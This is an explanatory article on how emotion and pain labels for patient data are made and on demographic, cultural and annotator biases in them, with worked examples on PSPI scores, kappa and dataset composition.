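# Demographic, cultural and annotator bias in emotion labels for patient data

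## How emotion labels for patients are made

Affective computing systems infer or respond to human emotion, mood or pain. In medicine they work mostly from video of patients' faces, audio of their voices and transcripts of what they said, and sometimes from heart rate or brain activity. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Affective Computing for Healthcare*, counted publications from 2019 to 2023 and found that the most common uses were diagnosing depression, recognising autism and estimating pain. *Facial Expression Recognition in the Deep Learning Era* (2026), a review of systems that read faces, gives the usual reason for interest in such systems: a camera needs no needles or electrodes, and a face may carry information when the patient's own words are unreliable or absent, as with newborns and people with advanced dementia.

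Nearly all of these systems learn from examples. Developers give a program thousands of recordings, each with a label. The label is the value the program has to learn to predict, such as "sad", "depressed" or a pain score of 6. It may come from the patient, a nurse, a psychologist, a specialist in facial muscles, or a student working through video clips at home. The program never has access to the pain itself. If the labels are too low for one group of patients, a program that learns them perfectly will also score that group too low. Its accuracy will still look excellent, because developers measure it against the same labels.

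### From recruitment to training

Two datasets show how these labels are made. The first, the UNBC-McMaster Shoulder Pain Expression Archive, accounted for about 41% of the published work on reading pain from faces by 2019, according to a review cited in *Computer Mediated Automatic Detection of Pain-Related Behavior* (Prkachin and Hammal, 2021). The second, DAIC-WOZ, is a set of interviews for research on depression.

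The first step is recruiting patients. *Painful Data*, the paper by Lucey, Cohn and colleagues on the shoulder archive, describes 129 people with shoulder pain, recruited from three physiotherapy clinics and through advertisements on a university campus. About a quarter were students. The portion released to other researchers covers only 25 of the 129.

Researchers then have to record the pain or emotion on camera. The shoulder patients lifted and rotated each arm as far as they could, then lay down while a physiotherapist moved it for them. They did this with both the painful and the healthy arm, so each patient served as their own comparison. Other teams induce pain artificially. *Towards Intelligent Pain Monitoring Systems*, a survey of the field, lists one dataset in which 140 healthy adults endured a cold-water task and another in which 20 healthy adults received electrical stimulation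 at four strengths. It is unclear whether a model trained on healthy volunteers in cold water can recognize pain from arthritis.

DAIC-WOZ uses interviews to get participants to talk. *The Distress Analysis Interview Corpus of human and computer interviews* (Gratch, Artstein and colleagues, 2014) introduced the larger collection it belongs to. Participants spoke with Ellie, an animated on-screen interviewer controlled by a human in another room, a setup researchers call "Wizard of Oz" (hence WOZ). The official documentation, *DAIC-WOZ Depression Database*, from the University of Southern California's Institute for Creative Technologies, lists 189 sessions. Each comes with audio, a transcript and facial measurements computed by software.

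After a patient is recorded, one or more raters label the recording. A rater can be a person or a program, and the number of raters varies considerably between projects. One of three certified coders scored the facial movements in each shoulder video, frame by frame, and a fourth coder reviewed the result. When several raters score the same clip, the team must combine their answers by majority vote, a plain average, or an average that gives some raters more weight. *Annotation practices in affective computing*, a student paper from Delft, looked at datasets of text, video, audio and brain signals and found that annotation practices varied in quality. Its main recommendation was that more than one rater should label the same material. If each clip has only one rater, nobody can tell whether a label reflects the patient's expression or the rater's habits.

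Last, developers turn the merged score into a training target, which also involves choices. Three teams used the same footage of the same patients, from the shoulder archive, but chose different training targets. Green, Shang and colleagues (2025), in *Gender Fairness of Machine Learning Algorithms for Pain Detection*, labelled every frame that scored above zero as "pain". An earlier team, whose work Prkachin and Hammal summarise, grouped the same frame scores into four levels: 0, 1, 2, and 3 or more. Lucey and colleagues trained their system for whole videos on the ratings of human observers, because they wanted it to mimic a human observer.

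### Four kinds of label

The most direct label is the patient's own report. For pain, this is usually a number from 0 (none) to 10 (the worst imaginable) or a mark on a ten-centimetre line, called a visual analogue scale. The shoulder patients marked such a line after each test to show the worst pain the test had caused.

For depression, DAIC-WOZ relies on the PHQ-8, a questionnaire with eight items. *Trends in depressive symptoms in Germany's adult population 2008–2023* lists them as low mood, loss of pleasure, disturbed sleep, fatigue, change in appetite, guilt or low self-worth, poor concentration, and slowed or restless movement. Respondents rate how often each has bothered them over the past two weeks, from 0 ("not at all") to 3 ("nearly every day"), for a total between 0 and 24. The DAIC-WOZ files include this total and a yes-or-no label, which is "depressed" for totals of 10 or more.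 Someone who answers 2 for mood, sleep and fatigue and 1 for four other items scores exactly 10, but would be labeled not depressed if any one of those answers were a point lower.

The threshold is reasonable for screening. *PHQ-8 Days* reports a sensitivity of 88% (the share of people with major depression who score 10 or more) and a specificity of 88% (the share of people without it who score below 10). The German paper cites a newer meta-analysis that puts both at 86%. But the answers cover two weeks while the recording covers only one conversation, so a participant can joke with Ellie throughout and still be correctly labeled "depressed".

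A second kind of label describes facial muscle movements. The Facial Action Coding System, which Paul Ekman and Wallace Friesen published in 1978, breaks any facial movement into numbered action units (AUs). AU4 lowers the brow, AU6 raises the cheeks, AU7 tightens the eyelids, AU9 wrinkles the nose, AU10 raises the upper lip and AU43 closes the eyes. Coders grade the intensity of most units from A (trace) to E (maximum), and analysts convert these letters to numbers from 1 to 5, with 0 for absent. Eye closure is scored only as 0 or 1. Prkachin and Hammal estimate that learning the system takes about 100 hours and that coding takes roughly 100 times the length of the footage, which explains why so few datasets have such labels.

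For pain, researchers combine six of these units into the Prkachin and Solomon Pain Intensity score, or PSPI:

PSPI = AU4 + max(AU6, AU7) + max(AU9, AU10) + AU43

Each "max" term counts only the stronger of two movements, because AU6 and AU7 both tighten the area around the eye, and AU9 and AU10 both involve raising the upper lip and the skin beside the nose. The highest possible score is 5 + 5 + 5 + 1 = 16. For example, a hypothetical patient lowers the brow at level B (2), raises the cheeks at C (3), tightens the lids at D (4), does not wrinkle the nose (0), raises the upper lip at B (2) and shuts both eyes (1). The score is 2 + max(3, 4) + max(0, 2) + 1 = 9. If this patient also pulls up the corners of the mouth, as people in pain sometimes do, the score stays at 9, because that movement (AU12) is not in the formula. A face with closed eyes and no other movement scores 1, which counts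 as "pain" under the rule that Green and colleagues used.

Clinicians supply the third kind of label, as a rating or a diagnosis. Nurses have standard scales for patients who cannot speak, such as the Critical-Care Pain Observation Tool. Prkachin and Hammal describe a study of newborns undergoing a heel prick, in which a program's judgments of pain or no pain matched nurses' ratings 96% of the time. Liu and colleagues point to MMDA, a dataset covering 962 people, in which professional psychologists diagnosed depression and anxiety from interview videos.

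The fourth kind of label is an emotion category that an observer picks while watching. In *Appraisal Dimensions Generalise Better than Emotion Labels for Cross-Age Affect Recognition*, Fournier, Azzakhnini and colleagues (2026) studied people doing computerised memory and attention exercises guided by a virtual assistant. Their collection began with older adults, some with mild cognitive impairment, and the 2026 paper adds 52 young adults. After training, six students of engineering, business and biology watched 1,496 of the young adults' clips, each about eight seconds long, and scored 23 emotions, including "angry" and "upset".

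The students' agreement on whether an emotion was present ranged from 70.3% for "happy" down to 51.8% for "sad", on a measure where guessing gives about 50%. "Sad" was also the rarest of the 23, so the students had little practice with it, but near-chance agreement on sadness is a concern for anyone who hopes to track low mood in patients. Fournier and colleagues kept the six students' answers separate instead of forcing a single one. Their models predicted each student's scores, and the team then compared the average prediction with the average score.

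Some researchers avoid human judgement altogether and use the stimulus as the label. In BioVid, a collection of heat-pain recordings, each clip is labelled with the level of heat applied to the skin. The label gives the exact temperature, but two people at the same setting may feel quite different amounts of pain.

### What is felt, shown and perceived

These labels describe different things, rather than measuring one quantity more or less accurately. Self-report describes what a person feels, or at least what they are willing and able to state. Action units describe visible facial movements. An observer's category or score records what somebody else perceives, and a clinician's diagnosis combines all three with the patient's history.

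The shoulder archive makes this unusually easy to see because it has three of the measures for the same movements of the same patients. Lucey and colleagues print four example faces with their scores. The PSPI below is for the most expressive frame of each video, and the other two scores are for the whole video.

| Example | PSPI (0–16) | Patient's own rating (0–10) | Observer's rating (0–5) |
|---|---|---|---|
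| a | 6 | 9 | 5 |
| b | 6 | 6 | 4 |
| c | 15 | 7 | 3 |
| d | 6 | 6 | 2 |

(The paper prints 14 for example c, but the muscle codes for that example add up to 15.) Three of the four faces have the same PSPI, but the observer's ratings for them range from 2 to 5. The patient with the strongest grimace reported less pain than patient a and also received a lower rating from the observer. Four faces picked for illustration can't show how the measures relate on average. Over the trials in the archive, the observers' ratings correlated with the patients' own at 0.74, which is strong for a psychological measure but leaves almost half of the variation in one rating unexplained by the other.

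Observers gave a zero, meaning no visible pain, to 92 of the 200 released videos, while patients gave a zero to only 35. So in at least 57 videos, more than a quarter of the set, the patient reported some pain and the observer saw none. A developer who trains a program on the observers' ratings teaches it that these videos show people without pain, while one who trains it on the patients' reports teaches it that nearly identical calm faces sometimes mean pain and sometimes don't. Neither developer has made a mistake in the data. Prkachin and Hammal note that in many studies a substantial share of people in pain show no behavioural sign of it, and warn against reading a low facial score as an absence of pain.

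Self-report is an imperfect basis for labels, though it is commonly called the gold standard. Prkachin and Hammal point out that people use the same scale differently and that their ratings shift with what they think others expect of them. In one of Prkachin and Hammal's studies, participants who had rated a cold-water test as the worst pain imaginable often chose a description that implied considerably less pain when asked again in words.

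### How far raters agree

Before they use labels from human observers, researchers usually check inter-rater reliability, meaning how far raters agree on the same material. The simplest figure is the share of cases on which two raters give the same answer. Its trouble is that two people who answer at random will agree some of the time, and they will agree very often if one answer is much more common than the other. Kappa corrects for this:

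κ = (pₒ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ)

Here pₒ is the observed agreement and pₑ is the agreement expected by chance, given how often each rater uses each answer. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance.

*Measuring Agreement in Diagnostics* (Vanbelle, Hernandez Engelhart and Blix, 2025) gives an example in which two obstetricians each sort 20 fetal heart traces into normal and abnormal. They agree that 6 traces are abnormal and 11 are normal, and they disagree on 3, so the observed agreement is pₒ = 17/20 = 0.85. The first doctor calls 30% of the traces abnormal and the second 45%. By chance, they would both choose "abnormal" for 0.30 × 0.45 = 0.135 of the traces and "normal" for 0.70 × 0.55 = 0.385, so the expected agreement is pₑ = 0.52. Kappa is (0.85 − 0.52) / (1 − 0.52) = 0.69.

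Suppose instead that two nurses sort 20 video clips in which pain is rare. They agree that 1 clip shows pain and 16 do not. Of the other 3, the first nurse alone sees pain in 1 and the second alone sees it in 2. Observed agreement is again 0.85. But the first nurse has labeled 10% of the clips "pain" and the second 15%, so the agreement expected by chance is 0.10 × 0.15 + 0.90 × 0.85 = 0.78, and kappa drops to 0.07 / 0.22, or about 0.32. Pain also tends to be rare in clinical recordings. In the shoulder archive, 82.7% of the frames have a PSPI of zero, and fewer than 1% score 7 or more.

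It helps to know which measure of agreement a dataset reports. Lucey and colleagues report 95% agreement between their muscle coders, which is a percentage and not a kappa. For the observers' pain ratings, they report a correlation of 0.80 between two raters over 210 trials. A correlation would still be a perfect 1 if one observer always scored a point lower than the other. A stable tendency to score higher or lower than others on the same material is called rater severity. When one severe rater labels most of a dataset, the labels reflect that tendency.

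Agreement statistics such as kappa cannot detect errors that raters share. For example, two nurses who both underrate pain in the same group of patients will show high agreement.

### Two biases and a real difference

Bias in a dataset can come from the people in it or from the labels on them. Composition bias means that the people or recordings do not represent the patients the model will be used on. Annotation bias means that the same expression gets systematically different labels depending on who shows it or who rates it. Chen and Joo (2021) made this distinction for images of faces in *Understanding and Mitigating Annotation Bias in Facial Expression Recognition*. They argued that developers had mostly focused on composition bias and treated label errors as random noise that a large dataset would average out.

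Their definition of an unbiased label is short. Let Y be the label, Z the group a person belongs to, and AU the muscle movements in the image. The labels are free of annotation bias if Y is independent of Z given AU. For the label "happy", which goes with raised cheeks (AU6) and raised lip corners (AU12), and for men and women, this becomes

P(happy | AU6, AU12, man) = P(happy | AU6, AU12, woman)

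In words: among people making the same face, the share who get the label should not depend on their sex.

The condition "given AU" limits the comparison to people who made the same facial movement, and an invented example shows why this matters. A dataset has 100 clips of men and 100 of women. Fifty of the men and 40 of the women grimace, all equally strongly. Raters write "pain" for all 40 grimacing women but for only 40 of the 50 grimacing men. Among people who grimaced, every woman got the label and one man in five did not. The overall counts hide this bias because more men grimaced, so 40% of each group is labeled "pain".

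The gap between 50 and 40 could come from the clinic's patient population or from how patients were recruited. If men in that population grimace more often, perhaps because more of them come in with torn tendons, correct labels would show 50 and 40, and a correction that forced the totals to match would introduce an error. If the gap arose because recruiters found the men on a surgical ward and the women at routine check-ups, it is composition bias. Telling these cases apart requires knowing how the patients came into the dataset and what population they came from, which the labels don't show.

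Chen and Joo's test depends on measuring facial muscles without bias. They used OpenFace, the same free software that produced the facial measurements in DAIC-WOZ, and first checked it against 24,600 images that experienced coders had scored by hand. OpenFace was right about raised cheeks in 85.9% of the images of men and 86.0% of those of women, and about raised lip corners in 88.7% and 88.5%, with no significant difference between the sexes. This is good evidence that it measures men and women equally well in similar images, but the result cannot be assumed to hold for newborns or people with dementia.

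The test also considers only facial expressions. It can show that raters treat the same grimace differently in two groups, but not whether that grimace goes with the same pain in both. If one group has learned to keep a straight face, its labels can pass the test perfectly and still understate what its members feel. The formula also doesn't cover the part of annotation bias that depends on who is rating, which can be seen only when several raters score the same recordings.

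Liu and colleagues argue that medical datasets have more problems than general ones because they are small and subject to a greater variety of biasing factors. They say that environment, age, occupation and race can affect both how people express emotion and how raters label it, and that doctors differ in their preferences and concerns when they collect and label data. The claim is plausible, but the passage contains no measurements. Its only citation, for the list of factors, is to MAFW, which is a database of facial expressions, not a study of patients or doctors.

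The survey's table of 15 recent medical datasets gives some indirect support to its claim that clinical data are low in volume. The datasets cover between 4 and 962 people, with a median of 60, and the smallest has 57,012 samples from its four subjects. AffectNet, one of the general collections that Chen and Joo examined, has about a million images. The survey also claims that clinical labels suffer from more kinds of bias than ordinary ones. Supporting that would require measuring the same biases in both settings, and Liu and colleagues cite no one who has done so.

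## Which patients are recorded and who is missing

A patient's recording reaches a dataset only if the patient lives near a participating clinic, hears about the study, qualifies for it, consents and can complete the task. Each step removes some people before any rater sees the recordings, so the mix of patients in the dataset can be severely biased even when every label is correct.

### How recruitment selects patients

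Most teams record the people who are easiest to reach. Verhoef and Fosch-Villaronga (2023), in *Towards affective computing that works for everyone*, suspect that emotion datasets contain so many people in their twenties because university groups recruit their own students. Patient studies also take shortcuts in recruitment. *The Digital Mental Health Study assessed feasibility of large-scale digital sensing* describes a depression and anxiety project that drew all its participants from the populations served by one healthcare system and university in coastal Southern California. Participants had to have an iPhone or borrow one from the study, and only about 2% borrowed one. The sample was diverse on many demographic and clinical measures, but the researchers acknowledge that recruiting over the internet may have missed people with the least access to digital devices.

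Data recorded in clinics also leaves out people who never sought help. *Context Matters* (2026), a comparison of methods for detecting depression from video, uses 135 interviews with 50 people from a University of Pittsburgh database, all of whom were already in treatment for diagnosed depression.

The recording task also excludes some patients. *A Pain Assessment Framework based on multimodal data* (Gkikas, 2024) describes the main datasets for pain research. In one of them, X-ITE, participants sat through 90 minutes of heat and electrical stimulation. In another, EmoPain, people with chronic back pain did exercises that included balancing on one leg for five minutes. Patients whose pain keeps them in bed would be unable to do either. *DementiaBank-Emotion* (2026) adds emotion labels to recordings of people with Alzheimer's disease describing, in English, a drawing of a kitchen, which excludes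 anyone who has lost the ability to speak.

Many teams deliberately exclude ill people. X-ITE, a pain dataset, excluded anyone with chronic pain, depression, a neurological condition or cardiovascular disease, and anyone who had taken painkillers beforehand. This makes for a cleaner experiment, but it leaves out people who live with pain. Verhoef and Fosch-Villaronga report that SEED, a collection of brain recordings, left out introverted people and people with unstable moods because its creators had noticed that their technology worked less well on them. A model tested on SEED is therefore tested on an easier group of people than the patients in a psychiatric ward.

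Language also matters for systems that analyze speech. Of the 25 studies in the meta-analysis *Diagnostic accuracy of deep learning using speech samples in depression*, 17 used English recordings, 5 Mandarin, 2 Hungarian and 1 Thai.

People can also drop out of the data after recording. Hu, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *See the Emotion*, built a system that turns brain signals (EEG) into simple cartoon faces. From MMER, one of their three datasets, they kept only the 14 participants whose facial contours were clear enough for the tracking software to succeed at least 95% of the time. Because raters disagreed, the DementiaBank-Emotion team set aside as ambiguous 137 of the 752 utterances by people with Alzheimer's disease, but only 9 of the 740 by healthy speakers. Its analysis of emotions therefore omits 18% of the patients' utterances and about 1% of the healthy speakers', and the omitted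 utterances are presumably those whose emotion is hardest to judge.

This last kind of loss can tie a group to a label. *Metrics for Dataset Demographic Bias* (Dominguez-Catena, Paternain and Galar, 2023) distinguishes representational bias, where a dataset has too few people from some group, from stereotypical bias, where a group is over- or underrepresented under a particular label. *The Delaware Pain Database*, a set of posed expressions, began with little representational bias by sex, since raters scored 294 expressions by men and 307 by women. But the published pain set, which required raters to see more pain in an expression than any other emotion, includes 153 of the men's expressions and only 76 of the women's. The database also has 113 neutral expressions by men and 127 by women. If the pain and neutral pictures were combined to train a program, 58% of the men's pictures and 37%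 of the women's would show pain, and the program could learn to treat a male face as a sign that pain is more likely. We can't tell from the counts whether the men posed pain more clearly or the raters saw it more readily in men.

### Two audits of emotion datasets

Two teams have counted who appears in emotion datasets generally. Saakyan, Hakobyan and Drimalla (2021), in *Representational bias in expression and annotation of emotions in audiovisual databases*, searched Web of Science and PubMed and found 130 datasets published between 1996 and 2020. Of these, 55 held only audio, 48 only images or video, and 27 both. The team then read the publications behind each dataset for the sex, age and race of the people recorded and of the raters. Often there was nothing to find:

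| Datasets (of 130) that report | For people recorded | For raters |
|---|---|---|
| Sex, in numbers | 94 | 18 |
| Age range | 49 | 9 |
| Race or ethnicity, in any form | 53 | 13 |

In datasets that reported gender, the typical share of men did not differ significantly from one half, among either the people recorded or the raters. Age was much less even. The average dataset covered ages from about 20 to 45, and few included children or people over 65. These figures probably overstate age coverage, because Saakyan and colleagues had to work from ranges. A dataset with ages 19 to 66 counted as covering seniors even if only one person in it was over 65.

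Race was the most unbalanced demographic characteristic. White people appeared in 33 datasets and made up 81% of their participants on average. Asian people appeared in 31, with an average share of 63%. Black and Latino people appeared in only 8, always as a minority, with average shares of 9% and 7%. These figures cover only the datasets that reported race. Most did not, and nobody knows whether those are more or less balanced.

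Verhoef and Fosch-Villaronga studied a smaller sample but looked at more characteristics, including health. They started from the datasets in a recent review and kept only those recorded in a laboratory, because collections scraped from the web have no information about the people in them. That left 26 datasets with 1,121 people, released between 1998 and 2018. Fourteen included a mean age, which was between 20 and 30 in 13 of them. People over 50 were rare. 4DFAB covered ages 5 to 75, but its youngest and older groups made up only 2.8% and 5.5% of its participants.

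Hardly any of the 26 teams mentioned including people with physical or mental health conditions. Three described their participants as "healthy", and a fourth excluded pregnant women, heavy smokers, and people with mental disorders or chronic disease. None of the teams mentioned religion, sexual orientation or civil status.

The two audits' results match on age and race despite different selection rules, so the finding is fairly solid for general emotion data. But they describe the data as of 2021 and 2023, and neither is an audit of patients.

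### What newer reviews add

More recent reviews cover data closer to the clinic but mostly count other things. In *Systematic FAIRness Assessment of Open Voice Biomarker Datasets*, Mahapatra and Mahapatra (2025) scored 27 public voice collections, 10 on mental health and 17 on diseases such as Parkinson's and Alzheimer's. They used 41 yes-or-no indicators of whether other researchers can find, open, combine and reuse the data. Most datasets were easy to find, but many had poor records of where the data came from. Scores were roughly flat between 2004 and 2025, falling only slightly, and the year of publication explained less than 3% of the variation. None of the indicators specifically covers patients' age or race. They also excluded datasets without clear documentation, so the weaknesses they found are those of the better-documented collections.

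*Large Language Models for Mental Health Prediction* covers 201 papers from 2019 to 2024 on language models that predict mental health from text such as clinical notes and social media posts. Only 21.4% of the papers reported any participant demographics. Age appeared in 17.4%, sex or gender in 15.9%, and race, ethnicity or cultural background in 5.5%. The number of participants was missing from 60.7%. A paper can omit demographics that its dataset records, so the datasets may be more complete than the papers. Still, these figures give no reason to think that reporting has improved since 2021.

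*Voice-Based Screening of Depression and Anxiety Using Machine Learning and Deep Learning* found a median sample of 118 people, and 35% of the dataset evaluations it covered had fewer than 100. Samples this small include very few people from any minority group. *MF-GCN* (2025), which presents a depression detector, describes the participants in common depression datasets as mostly young adults and native English speakers. It gives no count, and one of the datasets it discusses, AVEC2013, is German.

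### Clinical datasets side by side

The table below lists ten datasets used in research on pain, depression and dementia. The details of the pain datasets come mainly from Gkikas. The figures for AVEC2013 come from the review *Large Language Models for Depression Detection*, and those for the Italian Androids recordings come from *Interpretable Probabilistic Identification of Depression in Speech*, which uses them. A dash marks a detail missing from the descriptions used to compile the table, though the dataset's makers may have it.

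| Dataset | People | Recordings | Ages | Race | Who or what supplies the label |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| UNBC-McMaster (pain) | 25 patients | 200 videos | — | — | 3 certified muscle coders and a reviewer; observers; the patient |
| EmoPain (pain) | 22 patients, 28 healthy adults | — | — | — | 8 untrained raters for faces; 4 experts for movement; the participant |
| BioVid (pain) | 87 healthy adults | 8,700 clips | 20–65 | — | No rater; heat level |
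| X-ITE (pain) | 134 healthy adults | — | 18–50 | — | No rater; strength of heat or current |
| AI4Pain (pain) | 65 volunteers | 1,625 clips | 17–52 | — | No rater; level set by a tolerance test |
| DAIC-WOZ (depression) | 189 | 189 interviews | — | — | The participant (PHQ-8) |
| AVEC2013 (depression) | 292 | — | 18–63 | — | The participant (BDI-II questionnaire) |
| Pittsburgh (depression) | 50 patients (of 57 interviewed) | 135 interviews | — | In part | Clinicians, all women; number — |
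| Androids (depression) | 118, of whom 64 depressed | 228 | Mean 47 | — | Medical experts; number — |
| DementiaBank-Emotion | 108, of whom 54 with Alzheimer's | 1,492 utterances | — | — | Several raters |

Even the number of people in a dataset can be uncertain. *Manifestation of depression in speech* gives 219 participants for DAIC-WOZ, while the official documentation lists 189 sessions. *Speech-Based Depressive Mood Detection in the Presence of Multiple Sclerosis* (2025) uses 189 and breaks the participants down by sex and depression status, but not by age or race.

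Most adults in the pain datasets are healthy. Gkikas tabulates ten pain datasets, not including AI4Pain. Four consist of newborns, and the other six contain 314 healthy adults and only 47 adults with a painful condition (the shoulder patients and the EmoPain back patients). None of the ten focuses on people with dementia, one of the groups for whom developers most often propose pain-recognition systems. In the three pain datasets with a known age range, the oldest person is 65. *Automated Assessment of Pain*, a review of the field, attributes part of the problem to researchers building their models on a few databases that suited the technology. It calls for datasets that sample adequately for race, sex, age and culture.

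### Why missing records block a fairness test

A group fairness gap is a difference in a model's performance between groups, so measuring it requires knowing each person's group. Suppose a model assesses 1,000 patients in pain, 800 from group A and 200 from group B. It detects pain in 680 patients from group A (85%) and 120 from group B (60%). Without group records, evaluators can calculate only the overall detection rate of 80%, which hides the 25-point gap.

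To compare a model's errors across demographic groups, a tester has to link each error to a person's group, which a summary of the dataset's composition doesn't allow. Verhoef and Fosch-Villaronga report that the widely used CK+ collection of faces is 81% Euro-American and 13% African American. But when *Self-Certification of High-Risk AI Systems* (2026) trained an emotion model on CK+ and a second dataset, the images had no demographic data attached, so it could not analyze fairness by gender, race or age.

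The gaps are worst in datasets that combine several kinds of signal. Hu and colleagues state that no public dataset of EEG and faces has labels for race or culture, and that most people in the three datasets they used are between 18 and 35. They don't describe a systematic search, so they may have missed a small dataset. Without race labels, they could not check whether their own model works equally well across races.

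Some researchers use software to estimate missing demographic data. The *Self-Certification* team and *Biased Heritage* (2025), a study of how bias passes from facial expression datasets to models, both used FairFace, which estimates race, gender and age from a picture. *Biased Heritage* treats these estimates only as a proxy for what people would report about themselves. This caution is justified because, according to figures in *Unmasking LAION-5B* (2026), FairFace identifies race correctly for 93.7% of White faces but only 75.4% of others, and picks the correct age group only 60% of the time. Its age estimates would be a poor basis for auditing whether a pain model fails older patients.

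Errors of this size also make the gap in detection rates look smaller. If a program guesses the group of the same 1,000 patients and is right for 94% of group A and 75% of group B, it puts 48 people from group A into group B and 50 from group B into group A. If its mistakes are unrelated to how the pain model performs, the detection rates for the guessed groups are about 83% and 66%, so a true gap of 25 points appears as 17.

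Human viewers can do better when faces are easy to classify. In *SynPAIN* (2025), a set of computer-generated faces, two people identified the intended race or ethnicity in 93.0% and 90.5% of cases, and the intended age and gender every time. But these faces were generated to look like members of a given group, and real patients' appearance does not always indicate their group so clearly.

*Context Matters* left sessions with unknown race out of its fairness analysis, so its results apply only to people whose race was recorded. The results may not hold for patients who decline to state their race if those patients also differ in how they speak or look on camera.

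Datasets report even less about raters than about the people recorded. Only 13 of 130 datasets report the raters' race, so almost nobody can check whether raters label people of their own group differently. Even when a dataset describes its raters, they may be too alike to compare. All the interviewers in the Pittsburgh data were women, so researchers can't use it to find out whether men would have scored the same patients differently.

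### Why researchers leave these details out

Some omissions are deliberate and meant to protect patients. The *AVPENet* study, which developed a system that estimates pain from faces and non-speech sounds, did not systematically collect demographic information on newborns because its ethics board required researchers to gather as little data as possible on vulnerable groups. Without that information, no one can check whether the system is less accurate for some groups of newborns than for others.

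Privacy law and consent also limit what researchers can share. Ometov, Mezina and colleagues (2025), in *Stress and Emotion Open Access Data*, note that most biometric data can count as sensitive and personal. Their first search found 34 datasets on stress and emotion, but they ended up with only nine that were fully open. They attribute the lack of sharing to privacy, commercial interests and institutional rules. In a small study, such as one of 25 patients from a single clinic, exact age, sex and a minority ethnicity may be enough to identify someone, even without a picture. Broad categories lower this risk but make the record less useful. The *AVPENet* team acknowledges, for example, that its labels "Asian" and "Hispanic/Latino" each cover groups with quite different cultures.

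A recording may still reveal a person's demographic group when the label is left out. Hu and colleagues reduce each face to an outline of the eyebrows, eyes, nose, mouth and jaw so that nobody can recognise the person. They say these outlines may still differ between demographic groups, but call this speculative without proper data. If the outlines do differ, a model could still treat the groups differently, and testers could not measure this without a record of each person's group.

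## How age, culture, occupation and illness change what patients show

People who feel the same thing don't all show it in the same way, so even a dataset with the right mix of patients and perfectly consistent raters would contain differences between groups. Some of these differences come from the body, such as sagging skin or stiff facial muscles, and others come from habits learned at home or at work. The differences are real, but they lead to labelling errors when raters or scoring rules use a single standard for how everyone shows pain or sadness.

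### Same pain, different faces

Kunz, Prkachin and colleagues (2021), in *Faces of clinical pain*, coded the faces of people with shoulder pain during painful movements and looked for action units that tended to occur together. They found four patterns, which all included narrowed eyes, either alone or with an open mouth, a wrinkled nose, or lowered brows and closed eyes. Some patients also had a "stoic" pattern, with no visible movement. The patterns were fairly stable over time and resembled those from experiments with heat.

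Suppose that two patients with shoulder pain both rate it 7 out of 10, but their faces follow different patterns:

| | Patient A | Patient B |
|---|---|---|
| Own rating (0–10) | 7 | 7 |
| Brow lowered (AU4) | 2 | 0 |
| Eyelids tightened (AU7) | 2 | 2 |
| Jaw dropped (AU26) | 0 | 3 |
| Eyes closed (AU43) | 1 | 0 |
| PSPI | 5 | 2 |

Patient B's strongest movement is the open mouth, which isn't in the PSPI formula. If developers group the scores into 0, 1, 2, and 3 or more, as one team did with the shoulder archive, patient A gets the highest pain level and patient B the one below it. A model trained on these labels would learn that faces like patient B's mean less pain. A rule that counts any score above zero as pain would give both patients the same label, but it would still miss a stoic patient who also reported a 7.

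Adding the mouth to the formula would raise patient B's score to 5 as well. This change has some support, since *Automatic Coding of Facial Expressions of Pain* (Lautenbacher, Hassan and colleagues, 2022) includes mouth opening among the movements relevant to pain, and *Survey on Pain Detection Using Machine Learning Models* notes that later research added the mouth to the list. But people also open their mouths to talk, so the new formula would score some talkative patients too high.

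In *Pain and Disgust*, an experiment that induced both states, more than half of the recorded segments showed a single facial action, often a lowered brow or tightening around the eyes. A face with only one action can't score above 5 on the 16-point PSPI scale, however strong the movement is.

Stoic faces may be common too. Lautenbacher and colleagues chose their videos from an earlier heat-pain study of 126 healthy people. They dropped 26 people because of poor video, glasses or hair, then 44 of the remaining 100 because their faces did not respond consistently to the heat. The choice made sense because the researchers needed visible expressions to test facial-coding software, but their results describe only people who show pain fairly reliably.

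These differences don't necessarily put any demographic group at a disadvantage. In the earlier heat experiments, people's patterns were unrelated to their demographics or sensitivity to pain. A scoring rule would create a gap between groups only if one group showed the undercounted patterns more often. Prkachin and Hammal note that research on automated pain detection has not addressed these separate patterns.

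### Ageing faces

Age affects even a face at rest. Ko, Kim and colleagues (2021), in *Changes in Computer-Analyzed Facial Expressions with Age*, filmed 113 younger Korean adults, with an average age of 22, and 56 older ones, with an average age of 72. None had dementia or a diagnosed depressive disorder. Each person posed a neutral face and six emotions for 15 seconds each. OpenFace, the software that Chen and Joo also used, then scored the strongest instance of each movement. On the neutral faces, its average scores were:

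| Movement (scale 0–5) | Younger adults | Older adults |
|---|---|---|
| Cheeks raised (AU6) | 0.05 | 0.62 |
| Eyelids tightened (AU7) | 0.94 | 1.80 |
| Upper lip raised (AU10) | 0.03 | 0.57 |
| Lip corners pulled up (AU12) | 0.06 | 0.43 |
| Blink (AU45) | 2.41 | 1.22 |

The first three movements are part of the PSPI. Putting the averages into its two "max" terms gives 0.94 + 0.03 = 0.97 for the younger adults and 1.80 + 0.57 = 2.37 for the older ones. This is a rough estimate because the movements may have peaked at different moments in the video. By this estimate, software could give a calm 72-year-old about 1.4 more points of "pain" than a calm 22-year-old.

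Ko and colleagues suggest several causes, including deeper-set eyes, changes in the eyelids, and loss of tissue under the skin, which makes the contours around the nose and mouth stand out. They also suggest that older adults exaggerate negative expressions because they find faint ones hard to tell apart. Exaggeration might explain posed anger, but it doesn't explain a neutral face well. More likely, the software registers some folds and shadows as movement.

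Ko and colleagues consider measurement error unlikely to be a problem, but results from Lautenbacher and colleagues give reason to doubt this. They compared a commercial program, FaceReader 7, with certified human coders on 400 five-second videos of 40 people in pain from heat, half aged 20 to 39 and half aged 40 to 65. The program found only about a third of the facial movements that the coders had marked, and the coders confirmed only 43% of those it reported. The confirmed share, called precision, was significantly lower for the older group. Ko and colleagues used a different program, and nobody in this sample was over 65. However, Lautenbacher and colleagues cite a study of older people in pain in which OpenFace also agreed poorly with human coders.

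Measurements of muscle activity suggest the same. *Facial mimicry in its social setting* describes an experiment in which people aged 18 to 26 and people aged 65 to 83 looked at angry faces. The reaction of the muscle that draws the brows together did not depend on age. In a later experiment, younger and older women reacted similarly to happy, angry and sad faces, but only the older women consistently copied expressions of disgust. Reacting to a picture is different from being in pain, so these results don't establish whether age changes what patients show.

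Age has a small effect on smiles. *Demographic effects on facial emotion expression* reports that people aged 40 to 69 raised their cheeks more in happy faces than people aged 20 to 39, by about a fifth of a standard deviation. Several earlier studies found no age difference in expressiveness. By comparison, the gap in eyelid tightening on neutral faces in the Korean study was more than one standard deviation.

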